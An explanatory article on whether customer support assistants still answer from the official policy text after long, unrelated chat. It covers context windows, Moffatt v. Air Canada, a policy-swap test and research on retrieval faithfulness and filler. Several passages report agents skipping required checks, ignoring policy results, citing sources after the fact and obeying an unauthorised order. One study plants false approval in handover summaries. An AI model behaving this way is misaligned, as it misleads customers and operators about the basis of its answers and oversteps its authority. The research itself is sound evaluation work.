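# Long-context drift in customer support assistants: testing whether policy answers still come from the official source after unrelated conversation

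## How a support assistant gets its policy answers

A customer support assistant is a chat program that answers customers' questions on a company's behalf. Many now run on a large language model, a system trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some questions are about policy, such as how long a customer has to return an item, who pays the postage, or whether a sale purchase qualifies for a refund. For each policy, the company designates the current version of one text as authoritative. The assistant's answers should follow this text, called the canonical source.

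Support chats can run long, and much of what customers write is filler, meaning text unrelated to the policy question they ask later. Drift is a fall in how often answers follow the canonical source as the conversation grows, while the question and the policy stay the same. Knowing what text the model uses to write a reply helps explain how drift could arise.

### What the model receives

A language model does not retain any memory of a chat from one reply to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the interface is "stateless", and the developer sends the full history of the conversation with every request. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise describes each request to its models as independent. When a customer sends a fortieth message, the company's software collects the thirty-nine earlier ones,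 the replies to them and whatever else the model needs, and sends everything as one text. Although the customer sees a continuing conversation, the model receives a slightly longer document each time and writes the next part of it.

Everything in that document is the context. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the customer normally never sees. A shop's system prompt might give the assistant a name and a tone, list the issues it should pass to a human, and include some policies in full. The customer's messages and the assistant's replies follow in chronological order.

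The results of lookups appear among those messages. A lookup is a search or tool call that fetches policy text during the conversation. Usually, when the customer asks something, the model first writes a short structured request, such as a search of the help pages for "returns". The company's software runs the search and adds the result to the context before the model answers. One customer question can therefore take two or more calls to the model. Some companies have their software run a search automatically before every reply. In both designs, the retrieved passages stay in the context for the rest of the chat unless something removes them.

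The context also holds text the customer never reads, such as tool results and the model's own reasoning. These and the user's messages "all accumulate" (He, 2026, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). Anthropic's recent larger models keep the reasoning from earlier replies in the context by default.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input each time.

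Anthropic's guide mentions that a developer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from the invented history as it would from a real one. To test the assistant, a support team can therefore write a long conversation in advance, end it with the same policy question each time, and vary one thing between tests.

### How long is long?

Models process text in tokens, and developers measure text length in them. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens come to about 75 words in English. The ratio differs between languages and between models.

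The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for many of its current models and 200,000 for others. The limit covers the system prompt, every message, tool definitions, tool results, documents, and the reply the model is about to write.

Rough arithmetic shows how a support chat compares with these limits. An invented shop might have a system prompt of 1,500 words (about 2,000 tokens), including a returns policy of 300 words (about 400 tokens). A typical exchange might be a 30-word message and a 120-word reply, about 200 tokens together. When the customer's first message arrives, the policy makes up about a fifth of everything the model receives. After sixty exchanges, the context is around 14,000 tokens and the policy's share is about 3 per cent.

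That chat is longer than most customers would tolerate, yet it fills less than a tenth of a 200,000-token window. Bulky lookups, such as whole order histories or product manuals, would fill much more. Still, in an ordinary support conversation, the policy is unlikely to drop out because the window is full. If drift occurs, it would mostly occur while the right text is still in the context, so a larger window would not fix it. Anthropic warns in the same guide that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". The warning is about language models in general and does not quantify the effect for a short policy and a plain question about it.

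### Three places for the policy

The shop can put its returns policy in front of the model in three ways, and a long conversation affects each of them differently.

The simplest option is to write the policy into the system prompt. The policy then stays at the beginning of the text, and each new exchange puts more conversation between it and the customer's latest question. In the example above, about 12,000 tokens of chat separate the two by the sixty-first message. The policy is always there, because the software sends the system prompt with every request. Providers can also reuse their earlier processing of an unchanged opening and may charge less for it, but an edit near the top prevents them from reusing the processing of anything after it. A company with hundreds of pages of policy will be reluctant to send all of them every time, however, and will look for a way to fetch only what it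 needs.

A second way is to fetch the policy once and leave it in the conversation. For example, the customer may have asked about returning a different item in the fifth exchange, and a lookup added the returns page. As the chat continues, more text follows that page, leaving it in the middle of the conversation. By the sixty-first message, it is about 11,000 tokens back.

A policy in this position can also disappear from the context. Anthropic's guide to context windows describes several ways developers keep long conversations within the limit. One clears old tool results, such as the returns page. Another, compaction, replaces older conversation with a summary, which may not preserve the number of days. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest material first. After any of these, the assistant might be answering from a paraphrase of the policy, or with no policy text at all, and the customer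 would have no way to tell.

The third way is to look up the policy again for each question. This puts a new copy next to the question at the end of the text, however long the chat has been. It seems to be the best protection against length, because the policy is always close to the question. However, the lookup can fail to happen or return the wrong page. If the model decides whether to search, a long chat could affect that decision as well as the answer. Earlier copies of the page also stay in the conversation unless the software removes them, so if the shop changes its policy during a chat, the model could have two versions to choose from.

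Real systems mix these arrangements. A shop might keep a two-line summary of its returns policy in the system prompt and the full page behind a lookup. Anthropic's recent models also let an operator add a system instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening one, so a company can put a rule near the end of the text without waiting for a lookup. Anyone testing an assistant for drift needs to know which arrangement it uses, because a policy in the context can be 12,000 tokens before the question or right next to it.

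### The 23-day example

The same invented shop allows returns within 23 days. A customer opens a chat to ask where a parcel is, then talks about a house move, a neighbour's dog, and a dishwasher, bought from another company, that has stopped draining. The assistant replies politely to all of it. Dozens of messages later, the customer asks how long they have to return the item. The assistant answers 30 days, which is common at other shops.

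The customer posts the item back on day 27. The shop must either refuse a return that its assistant approved or accept one outside its policy.

A model can draw on its context and on what it learned in training. The shop's 23 days can come only from the context. The 30 days probably came from training, which would have included many returns policies with that figure. In a different chat, the wrong number could have come from a customer's remark that the shop had always given 30 days, a careless earlier reply, or an old version of the returns page retrieved by a lookup. Each of these is a rival source, meaning anything other than the canonical source that could supply an answer.

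The shop's period is deliberately an unusual 23 days, so that the two sources give different answers. If it were 30 days, the assistant would give the correct answer even if it ignored the policy completely, and nobody reading the transcript could detect the problem. A policy swap, which means asking the same question under two versions of the policy, extends this idea.

The transcript alone doesn't show whether the long chat caused the error. The assistant might have answered "30 days" even if the question had been the first message, which would mean it was faulty from the start. To call the error drift, the shop would have to ask the same assistant the same question in many short conversations and find that it answered "23 days" more often there.

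### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The 23-day shop is fictional, but customers do act on wrong policy answers from chatbots. The best-known dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, Canada. The decision describes the facts in some detail.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for travel after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt saved a screenshot of the reply, in which the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the airline's site where Air Canada ruled out bereavement requests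 after travel was complete.

Moffatt bought tickets in both directions at the regular price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

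Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, interpreted this, in his own words, as implying that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it a remarkable submission. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the relevant part.

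Rivers rejected all of this and found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and that the proper bereavement price was $979.48, so it awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

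The linked page was the closest thing in the case to an official source, but Rivers gave it no special standing. The airline had not explained why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. A company may tell its staff and software which text is authoritative, but on this reasoning a customer who relied on the chatbot has no duty to know which text that is.

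*Moffatt* shows what a wrong policy answer can cost a company, but it doesn't show that the length of the conversation caused the chatbot's error, or how often long chats produce such errors. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have been a language model. The decision quotes part of a single reply and does not record how many messages came before it.

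The decision carries limited weight elsewhere because it is a small-claims ruling. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026) that it does not bind South African courts. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision by June 2026, although a 2025 California law bars defendants from pleading that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". In May 2026 a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result against a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists. The court held that the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, and the ruling was still open to appeal in June, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify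 GmbH* (2026).

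## What it means for an answer to come from the policy source

A support team usually checks its assistant by comparing the answers with the policy and counting the matches. The resulting accuracy score does not separate whether an answer is right from whether it depends on the policy text. A customer who asks once needs only a right answer, but the company also needs the answer to depend on the policy, so that the assistant's answers change when the policy does.

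### Right answers and dependent answers

Suppose the returns page in the assistant's context gives 23 days, and the assistant answers "23 days" because of it. The answer is right and depends on the policy, which is what the shop wants.

Now suppose the shop extends its period to 30 days. An assistant that ignores the page and answers "30 days" from general knowledge was always wrong before the extension. Its answers are now always right, even though the assistant hasn't changed and its answers still don't depend on the policy.

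An answer can also depend on the policy and still be wrong. The shop counts its 23 days from delivery. A customer ordered on 27 February and received the parcel on 3 March, so the deadline is 26 March. The assistant takes the correct number from the policy but counts from the order date and answers "22 March". If the shop changed the period to 41 days, the assistant's wrong answer would change too. Putting the policy closer to the question wouldn't fix this error, but clearer wording or a date calculator might.

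The remaining combination is the "30 days" of the original 23-day example, which was wrong and had nothing to do with the shop's page.

A wrong answer copied from an outdated official page is harder to classify. A lookup retrieves last year's returns page, which gave 14 days, and the assistant repeats the figure accurately. The answer depends on an official text, but the canonical source is the current version. Editing the current page would not change the answer, because the fault is in the search index. Automatic checks can miss this error. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that common measures of factual support may pass a claim if any supplied document supports it, even when another contradicts it. With both pages in the context, "14 days" and "23 days" would both pass.

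### The policy swap

Sometimes a right answer comes from mistakes that cancel out. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether systems apply written rules correctly. One contained a tax program that should have allowed $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependant. It counted the one dependant twice and left out the taxpayer, so the total of $4,000 was still correct. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate, the total fell to $2,000 and exposed the second mistake. An assistant can be tested the same way, by changing one thing and checking the result.

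An answer depends on the policy if changing only the policy changes the answer to match. For the shop with the 23-day returns policy, a tester replaces "23" with "41" in the policy, leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and asks the model the same question again. If the answer changes from 23 to 41, it depends on the policy. If it stays at 23, the number came from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier reply. If it changes to 30, the edit affected the answer, but the answer doesn't match the policy.

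The follow rate summarises many such swaps:

follow rate = swaps in which both answers match the policy ÷ all swaps

A swap counts towards the follow rate only if each answer matches the version of the policy that was in the context at the time. Say a team runs 100 swaps, and the assistant answers correctly 90 times under the 23-day version and 80 times under the 41-day version. Its accuracy is 85 per cent. Its follow rate is between 70 and 80 per cent, depending on how many swaps have errors under both versions. An assistant that always answers "23 days" would have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a follow rate of zero.

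The second value should be unusual, like the original 23 days, so that general knowledge can't supply the right answer under either version. Unusual values also help trace errors, since an answer of 30 suggests the assistant used general knowledge and an answer of 14 suggests it used the old page. Neither planted number should appear anywhere else in the conversation, even in an unrelated detail such as a pet's age.

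Odd values make the test harder. *GuideBench* (2025), a set of tests built on company-style guidelines, covers the problem that such guidelines can conflict with what a model has learned about the world. *Absurd World* (2026) reports failures that arise specifically when explicit rules contradict a model's learned expectations. A low follow rate in short conversations might therefore be due to the odd values, so a team measuring drift should use the same values in short and long conversations.

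Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, ran a small test of this kind on a classifier, a model that outputs a verdict instead of a written reply. They edited rules on topics such as data storage, and chose 30 cases in which the edit should reverse the verdict and 30 in which it should not. The model's compliance verdict was correct under both versions in 21 of the 30 affected cases. When they shortened the data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the verdict stayed "compliant" in all six cases that broke the new limit.

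The same model also gave a separate safety verdict, which was correct in all 30 affected cases, but it wrongly marked as unsafe six actions that both versions allowed. A support team needs to test questions that a policy change doesn't affect for the same reason. For example, changing the returns period should not change the answer about who pays the postage.

Edits can also reveal that a prominent sentence has little effect. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that one AI agent writes for the agent taking over its work. In runs where the researchers had planted a sentence giving false approval, neutralising it cut the action it invited from 53 of 142 runs to 1. In a separate test, they neutralised restrictions that the first agent had written without any basis. The second agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentence and 119 after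 the edit, which is no clear difference. A reader of the summaries could easily have expected both kinds of sentence to matter.

### RAG-Stress

The closest large experiment to a policy swap is about general knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen systems. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a model answers from them. For each question, the researchers edited one statement in a supplied document so that it supported a particular wrong answer, and they left the question unchanged. In one example, the original document supported *Tomb Raider* and the edited one supported *Uncharted*.

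Zhou and colleagues first asked each system the questions without any documents and kept those it answered correctly. For these questions, the system's own knowledge and the edited document pointed to different answers, just as general knowledge and the policy do in the 23-day example. Their main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = answers that switch to the planted wrong answer ÷ questions answered correctly without documents

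An answer that mentioned both the right answer and the planted one did not count as a switch.

They also varied the instructions. The "Strict" version told the system to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even when they appeared mistaken. The "Soft" version let the system's prior knowledge override them. Strict instructions produced a higher misleading rate for every system on all three sets of questions, and the average gap was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points. On TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions, the averages were:

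| Systems tested by Zhou and colleagues | Misleading rate, Strict | Misleading rate, Soft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seven models accessed through their providers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four smaller open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to search for answers | 48.0% | 37.6% |

For a shop's returns policy, the "misleading" outcome is the desired one, because the shop decides its own returns period and the assistant should adopt the edited number. The rates look low by that standard. Even under Strict instructions, the seven models in the first row adopted the document's answer in only about a fifth of cases.

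A shop shouldn't necessarily expect a follow rate of 22 per cent. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose facts that the systems already had right, whereas a model is unlikely to have learned an invented shop's 23-day period in training. The misleading rate also scores only answers to the edited document, while the follow rate requires a correct answer under both versions. The more useful finding for a shop is that telling a system which source has authority made a consistent difference of roughly 12 points, although many answers still didn't follow the documents.

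The rate also depended on where the edited statement appeared in its passage. Under Strict instructions on the trivia questions, it averaged 37.0 per cent when the statement came at the end, 31.4 per cent at the beginning and 30.3 per cent in the middle. A smaller check on two models supported the higher rate at the end under Strict instructions but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. These results compare positions within one passage, so they provide little evidence about a policy thousands of tokens back in a chat.

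Edited documents can be unconvincing or contradictory, which would also lower the rates. Human reviewers examined 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88.1 per cent passed every check. Excluding those that failed a check raised the average gap between Strict and Soft from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so poor edits don't explain the effect of the instructions.

### Citations and quotations

Most teams rely on evidence that is easier to collect than a swap. In a sample requirement from arc42, a project that publishes software documentation templates, retrieved passages must support at least 98 per cent of a support assistant's factual claims. Every answer with factual claims about products, billing, cancellation or accounts must also link to an approved document. Those checks would catch many invented answers. But if the shop's return period were 30 days, an assistant could give that figure from general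 knowledge, link to the returns page and pass both checks.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this "post-rationalization", where a model produces an answer without regard to the documents and then finds one to cite. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the system also retrieved that document and it causally affected the statement. Under this definition, changing the relevant information in the document should change the statement or how the model reaches it. The policy swap applies the same idea to policies.

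In their own experiment, they tested whether Command R+, a model trained to give citations, would change which document it cited. They pasted short phrases from its answers into other documents and asked the questions again. When a new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57 per cent of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12 per cent if it was a random one.

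Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations switched in this way for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on questions about other web pages.

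They also found that one way of counting these cases was meaningless. In one version of the test, the apparent failure rate was 79 to 90 per cent, measured by how often the model cited the altered documents. But the researchers had chosen documents that the model was already citing for something else, so the rate without any planted words was 100 per cent. Anyone who edits a context needs to know what the model does without the edit. In a policy swap, running the model with the original policy provides that comparison.

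Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results, that citing the altered passage could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are now in it. They did not review the cases by hand to see how often this applied. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that citations move easily than that the answers came from general knowledge. It also used questions whose answers a model may have learned in training. Training is a less likely explanation for a correct "23 days", although that answer could still have come from a customer's remark or an earlier reply.

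A quoted sentence is somewhat better evidence than a link. If the assistant reproduces the shop's unusual wording exactly, the text was almost certainly in its context. But the assistant can quote the 23-day rule accurately and then wrongly tell a customer on day 27 that the return is fine.

### Lookups and near-misses

A logged lookup shows that the policy text reached the model, but agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, can retrieve the right information and act against it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents on long sets of company rules, found that they frequently ran a check that a rule required and then ignored the result. *CHI-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in healthcare administration. In failures that its researchers classed as hallucination, agents had accessed an average of 66.4 per cent of the policies they needed, but entered information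 that contradicted the policy text they had. Across all 6,750 runs, the average was 29.3 per cent, so agents also commonly failed to read the policies they needed.

If the assistant answers without looking up the policy, and the policy is not already in the system prompt or elsewhere in the context, the answer can't depend on the policy source, even if the answer is accurate.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reach the right outcome without making a required check. In one example, an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked that morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the airline's database ends up correct, and a test that examines only the database counts the cancellation as a success. The researchers call this a near-miss or latent failure.

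To find cases where an agent acted without the information it needed to apply a policy, the researchers used software that turns the written policy into code for checking each action. They ran the code on finished conversations and checked whether the information it needed appeared in the agent's earlier tool results. One researcher labelled about 400 conversations by hand, and the best version of the method matched all of those labels.

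Six models handled 50 simulated airline tasks four times each. Among the runs in which an agent tried to make a change, such as cancelling or rebooking a flight, 8 to 17 per cent were near-misses, with GPT5-chat highest at 17.3 per cent. The check agents skipped most often was whether a flight was available before moving a customer to it.

The missing information in these cases was usually about the booking or the flight, so the rates don't measure how often assistants answer without using the policy text. They do show that an assistant can reach the correct outcome even when it skips a step. The method also accepts any earlier lookup that returned the right information, so it would not catch an agent that ignored what it found.

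The numbers are much higher with a broader definition of procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a perfect outcome score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83 per cent). That figure combines different kinds of violation. In some, the model did a sum in the text instead of using the required calculator, which is a much smaller lapse than cancelling a booking without checking its date.

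Unlike citations and logs, a policy swap requires a second answer, so it can't confirm the source of a reply at the moment a customer receives it. A team that stores the full context can replay the conversation later with an edited policy, but the result describes how the assistant tends to behave and does not prove how it produced that reply. Citations and logs are still useful in live conversations for finding missing or outdated documents.

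### Hard examples

A customer asks about return postage, and a lookup adds the whole returns page to the conversation. Forty exchanges later, the customer asks how long they have to return an item. If the page is still in the context and the shop hasn't changed its policy, an answer taken from that page comes from the official source, regardless of the copy's age.

Testing becomes more complicated if the assistant has already answered "23 days" before the final question. Editing only the page leaves the old number in the earlier reply, so the experiment instead tests how the assistant handles a conflict between the two. Editing the page and regenerating the later replies lets the new number reach the final answer through either the page or the earlier reply. The simplest solution is to test with an unrelated conversation in which nobody has mentioned the number of days.

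If the shop changes the policy during the chat, the assistant's answer could come from the old copy instead of the new one. The current policy determines which customers the change affects. If it keeps the 23-day period for orders placed before the change, for example, an answer of 23 days for those orders matches the new text. For orders the change covers, a tester can leave the old copy at 23 days, set the new one to 41 and then to 17, and check whether the answer changes to match the new copy. The assistant cannot pass this test if no lookup fetches the new page.

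An exception makes the correct answer differ from the general rule. If a human agent has allowed one customer to return an item until day 35, the assistant should tell that customer 35 days under both versions of the policy. That unchanged answer would wrongly count as a failure in a standard swap, so the tester should exclude such conversations or score them separately.

The assistant also needs to know that the exception is genuine. In one *HANDBOOK.md* test, the written policy required one of two named people to authorise a dismissal before it could begin. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered an immediate dismissal, and an agent carried it out. A shop's policy should make clear who can grant an exception, and its software should pass the record to the assistant. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes failures in which the facts needed for a correct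 decision exist in a company's systems but not in the model's context. If the assistant lacks the record of the exception, an answer of 23 days would follow the policy but be wrong for that customer.

Most policy answers also need facts about the customer, so not every use of the conversation is drift. For the parcel delivered on 3 March, the correct deadline is 26 March under the 23-day policy and 13 April under the 41-day version. The number of days should come from the policy and the delivery date from the conversation or the order record, and changing either should change the answer.

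Some of these facts need checking. *Near-Miss* describes a clinic customer who asks for an appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost every agent the researchers tried accepted the claim without looking it up. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, built a system that guides agents through a company's procedures. It accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but takes customers' choices and consent from their own messages. Under that rule, the assistant could accept that a customer prefers an exchange to a refund, but would need to look up when the parcel arrived.

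Finally, the policy may not answer the question. For example, the shop's page might give the returns period without mentioning opened software. Xiao and Cai call a decision "underdetermined" when the policy and the facts leave it open, and they stress that this doesn't make the opposite decision correct. Even carefully prepared tests contain such gaps. In one benchmark they audited, two cases looked identical to the model, but the reference answer was "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. *PolicyBank* (2026) found gaps in the policies of a customer-service benchmark, and its researchers had to clarify each one by hand.

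When the page doesn't cover opened software, the assistant should tell the customer so and pass the question to someone who can decide. A modified swap can test this, using one version of the page with a sentence that allows returns of opened software and another version without it. The assistant should answer "yes" when it has the first version, and when it has the second, it should explain that the policy doesn't cover the question. If it answers "no" both times, it is probably relying on what other shops do.

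## Unrelated filler: the effect of length and the effect of distraction

Sixty exchanges about a house move and a broken dishwasher make the model's input longer and add content that could distract the model from the returns policy. If length alone lowers the follow rate, a shop should keep its chats short. If distraction is the cause, long chats are tolerable, but the shop should look at what customers and lookups add to them.

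Several researchers have tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction by keeping a question and its evidence fixed and changing only the surrounding text. None tested company policies or measured a follow rate, so their results apply to the 23-day example only to the extent that their tasks resemble it.

### What counts as filler

Text is filler for a policy question if deleting it would not change the correct answer and nothing in it could be mistaken for an answer. The same text can be filler for one question and not for another. The dishwasher story is filler when the customer asks how long they have to return the shop's parcel, but it would matter if they asked whether the shop also repairs dishwashers.

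People call at least three kinds of text irrelevant:

- **Blank or meaningless padding** is filler. In the shop's chat, it could be hundreds of empty lines that came along with a pasted email.
- **Coherent text on another subject** is filler too. The house move, the neighbour's dog and the dishwasher that won't drain all belong here.
- **Look-alike text** resembles the answer without containing it, and it isn't filler. Suppose the customer mentions that the dishwasher's maker allows 14 days to report a fault. Deleting the remark wouldn't change the correct answer, but a careless reader could take 14 days for the shop's returns period.

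Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models, calls look-alike text a "distractor". A customer's claim that this shop allows 30 days is stronger than a look-alike because it answers the question directly.

Even one sentence on another subject can measurably lower a model's score for the correct answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different text before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit for "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the logit by 2.6. A sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3, while the single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2. A true sentence about the capital of France raised it by 1.8, apparently because it showed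 the model what kind of answer to give.

A lower score for "Berlin" does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, and the sentence about computers does not suggest another city. But Kukreja and colleagues found that such text also reduces accuracy on complete tasks. They traced part of the loss to about 1 per cent of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model writes the next one. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads attended partly to it and took less information supporting the right answer from the question. The five models were base models, which are not trained as chat assistants, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a support product.

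### Adding length without content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted filler between the two. A support assistant's context has the same layout when the shop's policy is in the system prompt and the customer asks about it after unrelated conversation.

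The researchers tested models on four tasks: adding three of 50 listed numbers, school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming exercises. They first used essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler, then whitespace. In a further version they masked the filler, so the model could not read it, although it still counted towards the distance between the evidence and the question.

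The shop's sixty-exchange chat comes to about 14,000 tokens. With about 15,000 tokens, two small open models lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model and task in Du and colleagues' experiment | Score without filler | Loss with essays | Loss with whitespace | Loss with masked filler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 96.0% | 60.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 87.8% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
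| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 63.2% | 20.0 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 57.3% | 40.9 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, sums | 68.0% | 47.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 70.6% | 28.9 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, exam questions | 54.1% | 16.9 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.8% | 23.8 | 6.7 | 10.4 |

The scores without filler come from the essay version, and the other versions started up to six points lower. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's score on the sums had fallen by 85 points with essays, 48 with whitespace and 50 with masked filler.

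Essays reduced accuracy more than whitespace did in every row, so content matters, but the models also lost accuracy when the filler was only whitespace. They could usually still find the evidence. When asked, Llama recited the evidence and question word for word on 97 per cent of the exam problems, both without filler and at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24 points. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone reduces accuracy, and they suggest having the model recite the evidence before it solves the problem.

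The model recited the evidence in separate runs, so the recitation shows that it could find the evidence, but not whether it did so while solving the problem. The contrast is still useful for a shop. Quoting "23 days" from the policy is close to recitation, which mostly held up, while working out that a parcel delivered on 3 March must go back by 26 March is closer to the arithmetic, where the losses were largest.

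The researchers also moved the evidence next to the question, with the whitespace before both, which is roughly where a fresh lookup would put a policy. At 15,000 tokens, the two models still lost 6 to 16 points, depending on the task.

Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 7.0 points on school maths, 1.0 on exam questions and 3.1 on programming. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on the sums, and its school maths improved by 6.2 points. Claude's results are harder to use. The model lost 67.6 points on exam questions, far more than any other commercial model lost on any task. Its figures for sums and programming are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once.

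### Liu's objection

A year later, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking experiment and questioned what it measures. With 30,000 masked tokens, two open models did lose accuracy on exam questions, by 11 to 18 points. But a model encodes the position of every token, and masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which the model never encountered in training. That gap could cause the loss even if length has no effect.

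To check, Liu used a simpler task in which one sentence in a long text gives a code, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to supply the code at the end. The surrounding text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of this text visible, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 48 to 54 per cent when the same text was masked. If length caused the loss, accuracy should have fallen at least as much with the text visible.

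Whitespace was also a poor neutral control. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent without filler and 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0 per cent with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. Customers don't send thousands of tokens of whitespace, so some of the losses in the table probably don't apply to support chats. However, Liu did not test exam questions with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

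Text that competed with the evidence reduced accuracy far more than unrelated filler did. Liu also tested a version that surrounded the sentence giving the river's code with others of the same form, such as codes for other things. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In shorter texts, where the causes could be separated, nearly all of the loss came from sentences that gave a second code for the river, while codes for other things made almost no difference. Across five small models, accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent without a second code for the river and 25 to 52 per cent with at least one.

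The explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. Each earlier token receives a score for how well it fits what the model is looking for, and its share of attention depends on all the other scores:

attention on the evidence = e^(score of the evidence) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy is a single token with a score of 10, so it contributes e^10, or about 22,000, to the sum. Adding 12,000 unrelated tokens with a score of 0 contributes another 12,000, which leaves the policy with about 65 per cent of the attention. Adding one near-copy of the policy with a score of 10 instead leaves it with 50 per cent. In Liu's 126,473 trials, the attention left on the evidence accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much support the right answer lost, depending on the model, while length accounted for at most 8 per cent. This is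 a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

A second code for the river is a rival source, and the text gave no indication of which code to use, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The experiment therefore exaggerates the danger for a shop that has told its assistant which text is authoritative. It also doesn't test the effect of meaningful but unrelated conversation, such as a customer's account of moving house, because its filler was random words and repeated sentences.

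### Coherent chat, look-alikes and the wording of the question

The 18 models in Chroma's July 2025 report included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out short relevant passages for a model to read, so it benefits commercially from evidence against long inputs. But it published the code for its experiments so others can repeat them.

In most of its experiments, Chroma placed one sentence in a long text and asked models about it. In one experiment, the sentence was a writing tip from a college classmate, "to write every week", and the surrounding text was either essays or research papers. Chroma tested eight lengths and eleven positions for each combination. Accuracy fell as the text grew, but the sentence's position made no notable difference.

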